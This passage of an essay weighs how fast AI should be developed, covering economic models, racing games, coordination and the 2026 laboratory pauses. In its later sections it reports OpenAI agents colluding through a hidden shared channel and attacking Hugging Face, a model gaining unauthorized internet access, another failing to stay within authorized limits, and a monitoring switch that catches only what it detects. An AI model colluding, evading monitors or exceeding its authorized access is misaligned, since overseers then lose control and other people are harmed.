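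In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster lies ahead, and if one does, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the 20 percent to about 8, and 40 years reduce it to about 3. If the disaster happened, half the sectors couldn't switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times what a sector produces.

Adoption should then start slowly and speed up. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, under their formula about 3 percent of sectors use the new one after 20 years, 29 percent after 30, and all of them soon after 40. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years.

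Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this odd result. The first is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The second is that most of the benefit of rapid growth lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of it. The second reason makes sense for a planner who adds up output over centuries, but not for a patient who needs treatment this year.

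Their conclusion about growth reverses if the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the new technology produces there, and faster growth then justifies faster adoption, though still in stages. They also assume that people learn at the same rate however many sectors adopt, which rules out the accelerationist's reply that wider adoption speeds learning. They admit that early use might teach people about the dangers or add to them, and that faster adoption could be best if rules prevented misuse. The 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations, not a timetable for AI.

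Acemoglu and Lensman's result about companies depends less on the exact numbers. A company that bears only part of the harm will adopt too early. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order, since a social media platform can profit from spreading disinformation that is terrible for a democracy. The same tax on every sector would slow adoption but wouldn't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely while high-risk ones wait. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the EU's sandboxes are supervised trials.

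Some economists prefer to make companies pay for harm after it happens. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many of the cases it models. But as Shavell points out, liability won't work for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company can't pay for all the damage.

### What extra income is worth

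Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied a starker choice. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction, and society has to decide how long to run it. It should go on until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is roughly 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the right side is 10, so they should run the AI until the left side reaches 10. If the risk is 2 percent, the right side is 5, which is already below the left side, so they should never start.

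How long they should run it depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they are. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Extinction risk of 1% a year | Extinction risk of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run for 40 years; consumption rises 55-fold; 33% chance of extinction | Never start |
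| 2 | Run for 4.5 years; consumption rises 57%; 4% chance of extinction | Never start |
| 3 | Run for 2.4 years; consumption rises 27%; 2% chance of extinction | Never start |

Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", but both are well within the range that experts consider possible, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to go ahead. The model can show why reasonable people disagree. Someone who thinks more money keeps improving life may accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while someone who thinks a comfortable person has little more to gain will accept almost no risk. Jones adds that the poor have more reason to gamble than the rich, since extra income does more for them.

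When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has a maximum, however wealthy a person becomes. With γ at 2 and Jones's other figures, an average American is already at six sevenths of that maximum, so she should refuse infinite wealth if it came with more than a one-in-seven chance of death.

The acceptable risk is higher if AI extends life. If AI doubled the years people had left, someone who cared only about the expected number of years would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death. Jones finds that large reductions in mortality can make large existential risks acceptable even when γ is high. Andreessen's argument about cures is therefore stronger than his argument about abundance.

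Jones's simple model leaves out the possibility that safety improves while people wait. Houlden (2024) added this possibility in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of the model for the Effective Altruism Forum. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing. With the corrected code, pausing for some time is the best choice in certain cases.

Spending money on safety is another alternative to stopping. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a later paper of his on how much to spend, and his figures suggest it could be a lot. He values a 40-year-old's life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years of average consumption.

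### When growth makes the world safer

Jones's model treats a world that stops using AI as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that people already live with dangerous technologies, so stagnation has its own risks. They find that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

The argument relies on a distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Goff (2025) explains. A state risk lasts as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk because each year brings some chance of a war. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once that technology is established.

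Suppose a society faces a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year until it develops better defences. The total risk is about 39 percent if that takes 50 years, but about 22 percent if faster growth cuts the time to 25. Growth may also help by making people richer and more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a theory that pollution first rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

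Transition risks work differently. Suppose a dangerous invention would be safer if its development took five extra years. With a yearly state risk of 1 percent, those years add almost 5 percentage points of other risk, so the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the invention's risk by more than that. With a yearly state risk of 0.1 percent, the reduction has to exceed only about half a point. Whether to hurry depends on how dangerous the present is and how much safety each extra year would add.

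In an earlier version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) say that acceleration typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself adds to the danger. Some critics of AI companies think both are happening. In a version he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner had also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to safety research fall quickly.

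The newsletter post *AI acceleration* cites the 2024 version under the heading "Why faster may be safer". That goes beyond the result, because the 2024 version deals with acceleration in every sector, including vaccines and safety research. A policy that speeds up only AI could bring the dangers forward without the defences, which is the problem Buterin's d/acc is meant to avoid. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* adds that the result may fail if the coming peak in risk is very high, as it might be with AI. The commenter also points out that people can spend a larger share of their resources on safety without slowing growth.

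### People alive now and people who may live later

Bostrom has given two very different answers to the question of speed. The first, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), appears to make an overwhelming case for haste. It estimates how many people could live around other stars and concludes that, even on the most cautious count, each second of delay in settling the local group of galaxies loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

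Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years to someone who wants as many good lives as possible. But Bostrom added that this doesn't hold for someone who cares mainly about people who already exist. Those people will die during a long delay, so someone with that view has to weigh speed against safety.

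His 2026 paper works out that case. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if the risk is below about 97 percent. He compares this to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

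The 97 percent limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33 percent. Bostrom recognizes that few people would bet their lives even at 33 percent, because they value the years they already expect more than distant extra ones. His later calculations allow for this and favour somewhat longer waits.

They also allow safety to improve over time. In the simplest version, waiting another year makes sense as long as it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 2.5 percentage points, the amount that ordinary deaths add each year. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. If safety work reduces it by 1 percent of its value each year, launching immediately is best under his formula, because waiting achieves so little. If the risk falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about three years, and if it falls by nine tenths,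 about fifteen months. After the three-year delay, the launch would still have a roughly 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

Someone who counts future generations would find that appalling. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion expects people to quote its surgery comparison as a vague endorsement of speed. Bostrom says in a note to the forum version that he had planned to analyse the interests of future people too, but left them out because the paper was already too long. The two papers are consistent because they answer the question for different groups of people. A government that cares about both groups can't use either answer on its own.

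Häggström's label fits only part of the 2026 paper. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system. In many of his cases, the best plan is therefore to develop it quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm by driving research underground, or by letting chips and algorithms improve enough to cause a sudden leap later.

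The case for moving quickly at first depends on a pause at the end, which a developer can't count on getting. Bostrom thinks a company could safely use its lead over its rivals to run extra tests, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. If the tests take a year, the company will have to persuade its rivals to wait too.

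## Competition and the claim that AI development cannot be stopped

A company that asks its rivals to wait will probably be told that nobody can stop AI. This may mean that AI development would continue even if everyone tried to stop it together, that no single company or country can stop it alone, or that anyone who stopped alone would hand the lead to somebody worse. Land makes only the first of these claims. The other two describe a coordination problem, which people can sometimes solve.

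### Two laboratories and a choice

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to race or to slow down and test more. In this invented example, the first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for A, and the second shows how good it is for B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B slows, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so they both get 4 when they could both have had 8 by slowing. Land's claim would need a table in which slowing isn't an option.

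A government can make slowing the better choice by penalizing laboratories that race. With a penalty of 4 points, racing is worth 6 against a rival that slows and 0 against one that races, less than slowing is worth in either case. Any penalty above 3 points is enough if every laboratory that races is caught, but if inspectors catch only one in four, the penalty has to be above 12.

Sometimes verification is enough without a penalty. Suppose racing alone is worth only 7, because a laboratory that wins by cutting corners may lose control of what it built. A then prefers to slow as long as B does, and races only if it fears that B will race, so it only needs to see that B has slowed. Whether an agreement needs penalties as well as verification therefore depends partly on how dangerous each side thinks winning would be.

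### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety such a race would sacrifice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

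A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* stands for enmity, which represents the fear that "somebody worse" will win. At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins, and at 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of *n* teams chooses

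safety = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is smaller.

A team that takes slightly less care is slightly more likely to win, which matters more to the team when enmity is high. But taking less care also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more rivals, there are fewer such cases, so the added danger matters less to the team.

Putting µ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

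| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

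Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that a race is always at least as safe when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, as when they know only their own or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, while teams that know nothing do neither. If teams do have information, then at low levels of enmity and skill it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own.

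The teams in the model can't make agreements, so this result may not apply to verification, even though verifying an agreement requires rivals to learn about each other. Armstrong and his co-authors note that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and they recommend shared projects and mergers to reduce enmity and the number of teams. Inspectors could also check a laboratory's precautions without telling its rivals how advanced its work is. The model describes well what happens without coordination, but it gives no reason to think coordination is impossible.

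### Whether dropping safeguards wins the race

Politicians who put the race with China first often conclude that their country must forgo safeguards. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and summarizes it as winning first and fixing problems later. He says it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers significantly, and winning the race makes a country safer. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

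Abiri's best evidence is that the American lead over China has shrunk. On a website where people compare chatbots' answers, the top American model's advantage over the top Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure at the time. He attributes this to cheaper training, published models, leaks and researchers changing jobs. People's preferences between chatbots are a poor measure of military power, but other abilities spread through the same channels.

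Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. The median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Drug companies paid for much of that improvement through fees, which the regulator used to hire reviewers. This shows that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but not that drugs reach the market faster with review than without it. Abiri also mentions that a Chinese security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. He uses the example to show that China regulates AI too, but it also shows that a rule can delay a product by months.

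Abiri argues on security grounds that a country racing without safeguards will spread dangerous tools to its adversaries. Thieves can copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone can modify a model that its developer has published. He also argues that a state can't recall a very capable system that has escaped its control, so coming first doesn't protect a country that built its system carelessly.

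Two of these arguments are in tension. If American companies are only a few months ahead, a six-month delay could erase their lead. Abiri can reply that such a short lead matters little. That is true of an ordinary technology, where a country that falls behind this year can catch up next year.

The best answer from those who put the race first is that AI may not be an ordinary technology. If AI systems begin to build better AI systems, a short lead may briefly be worth a great deal. A developer six months ahead is twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A government with such an advantage might be able to disable its rival's systems or impose rules on it, and an authoritarian government might use the advantage to stay in power for good.

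This answer gives a country a reason to protect its lead, but only a weak reason to drop safeguards. Theft of the model weights would erase the lead at once, so the leading country has the greatest need for tight security. Progress that fast would also leave engineers very little time to notice that a system had stopped obeying them. Export controls on chips can slow a rival without making the country's own laboratories less careful.

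In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) calls the race argument a "self-serving con". Hyams used to run the job site Indeed and is on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. He points out that the administration making the race argument also reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. He says Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and advance largely by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. He expects the Chinese to slow down if the Americans do.

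Hyams thinks China is far behind, while Abiri thinks it has nearly caught up. They are measuring different things, since a company with few chips can stay close to the leader by copying it. Such a company would find it much harder to overtake the leader, even if the leader slowed down. But the company wouldn't have to stop when the leader did, and a long enough pause would let it move ahead.

### The pauses of 2026

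Developers had reasons to stop in 2026. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which employees of the leading laboratories asked the industry to prepare in case a slowdown became necessary. The debate changed when people learned more about the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board for months of training, and OpenAI noticed only after the attack.

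In August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). One part of the pause lasted two weeks, and the company later said it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In September a configuration mistake gave a model in training limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training its most powerful models again. It resumed on 1 October with the models offline, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

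OpenAI has since installed a central switch called Control Room. The software that runs a model needs permission from Control Room before the model can produce any output. A second model monitors the one in training and can order a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it is working again. This is control in the strict sense, but it works only on departures that the monitor detects and on models that run through the switch, so OpenAI keeps checking for models that don't.

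On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He said less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

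Amodei thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that today's models are capable enough to learn from, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the earlier option-value example, he thinks the chance of learning something by waiting has risen.

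He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step matters most for the table above, because without outside evaluators no company could tell whether its rivals had slowed. Anthropic promised to take that first step on its own, and the White House accord later encouraged similar arrangements elsewhere.

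Politicians mostly answered that the companies should begin with themselves. Basu reports that US House speaker Mike Johnson agreed with Sacks about this and rejected an emergency moratorium. Johnson said he would recall the House to vote "if we had the solution", and proposed a meeting between the president, congressional leaders and the AI labs.

OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September Reuters relayed a report that it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. But on 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Perhaps the newer model met the standards that the older one had failed, which embedded evaluators could check more easily than outsiders can. Exame also relays accounts from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic that unreleased models had become harder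 to control, and that the companies were discussing whether to withhold some of them permanently.

### Speed limits

Anthropic went further at the end of November by delaying the initial training of its next model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI's two pauses had followed incidents, but Amodei said no incident had caused this delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's security and alignment first, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied. Smaller internal research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

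In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These statements are consistent only if "infeasible" refers to the whole industry, since a company can stop its own work. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, to pace AI progress in general, and to set a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors.

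The speed limit would be a waiting period before each new frontier model could be used for research on future models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, says Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

Suppose an AI system takes 30 days to build its successor, and each successor takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would fit into 60 days. A rule that made each new model wait 60 days before starting on the next would allow only six generations in the first year. It would also guarantee at least 60 days between generations for making decisions, whereas Land expects the process to eliminate the time for them.

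A waiting period limits how often new models appear but not how much better each one is. OpenAI has proposed measuring that improvement by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but points out that perplexity captures only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart and the later model was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. OpenAI also admitted that competitors can tell from its figures where it stands. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, that sort of knowledge raises the risk.

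Some critics thought Amodei was asking for too much. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes AI videos, objected that Amodei had explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

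### What the pauses show about inevitability

Companies with billions of dollars at stake stopped training runs, held back a finished model and delayed the next one. That is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can stop any part of AI development. Some of them may have acted to avoid lawsuits or protect their reputations, but self-interest can also restrain development.

Land always accepted that people could delay the process, so someone who agrees with him could see the pauses as mere delays. They lasted for weeks, covered only part of the companies' work and ended when the companies chose. A better test of his view would be a pause that a company kept to even after losing its lead because of it. Anthropic's delay comes closest so far. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

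The year's events support the claim that no company can stop AI alone. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. When Anthropic slowed itself down, as Sacks had suggested, its rivals kept going, which is consistent with the table. This is a reason to want a rule that binds all of them, but it doesn't show whether such a rule would work.

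### China

A rule that bound every American company would not bind Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That lead limits how much time American companies could spend on safety work without falling behind. With a nine-month lead, they could spend six months on it and still be ahead, but they could not spend three years.

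In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks a slowdown would have to last many years, so a slowdown in one country won't be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The plan depends on how much of its lead the United States would lose before the talks failed. But Lifland recognizes that China's choice may depend on America's, which people who call the race inevitable tend to overlook.

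After President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue. A hotline can prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side may build. Abiri says that China has opposed any framework that might hold back its AI, while Washington has rejected strict international caps because it expects authoritarian rivals to ignore them. Each government is objecting to the outcome in the table where it slows and the other races.

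China's rulers also have their own reasons to want control of AI. Hyams reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, called in September for tighter control of AI because it threatens the party's rule. A government that fears what AI might do at home could prefer a joint slowdown to winning alone, in which case inspection might be enough. But a ministry can censor chatbots without slowing the training of powerful models, so his remark is only weak evidence that China would agree to a slowdown.

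### Earlier cases of restraint

Scientists and governments have held back useful technologies before. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists said it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until people had settled the safety questions and broadly agreed that it was acceptable. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. About seventy countries had banned the practice by 2020. No race to create such babies followed, even though the tools are fairly cheap.

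However, editing embryos offers far less profit than AI and no military advantage. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. In 2025 a few American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing, so the restraint may weaken as the technique improves.

Amodei's proposal is closer to what biologists did in the 1970s. They paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, agreed to match the precautions to the risk of each experiment, and then resumed work. Abiri cites this as proof that scientists can proceed under careful controls, and the field did flourish. But most of those biologists depended on government grants, so officials could enforce the rules by withholding money. AI companies don't need those grants; Anthropic, for example, raised $81.3 billion by selling shares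 in November, according to UA.News.

Weapons treaties are a better comparison for rival states. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. The 1993 convention banning chemical weapons has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining, so inspection didn't prevent all cheating. Most armies could also give up chemical weapons without losing much military strength, because they had other weapons that worked better, but they have no such substitute for advanced AI.
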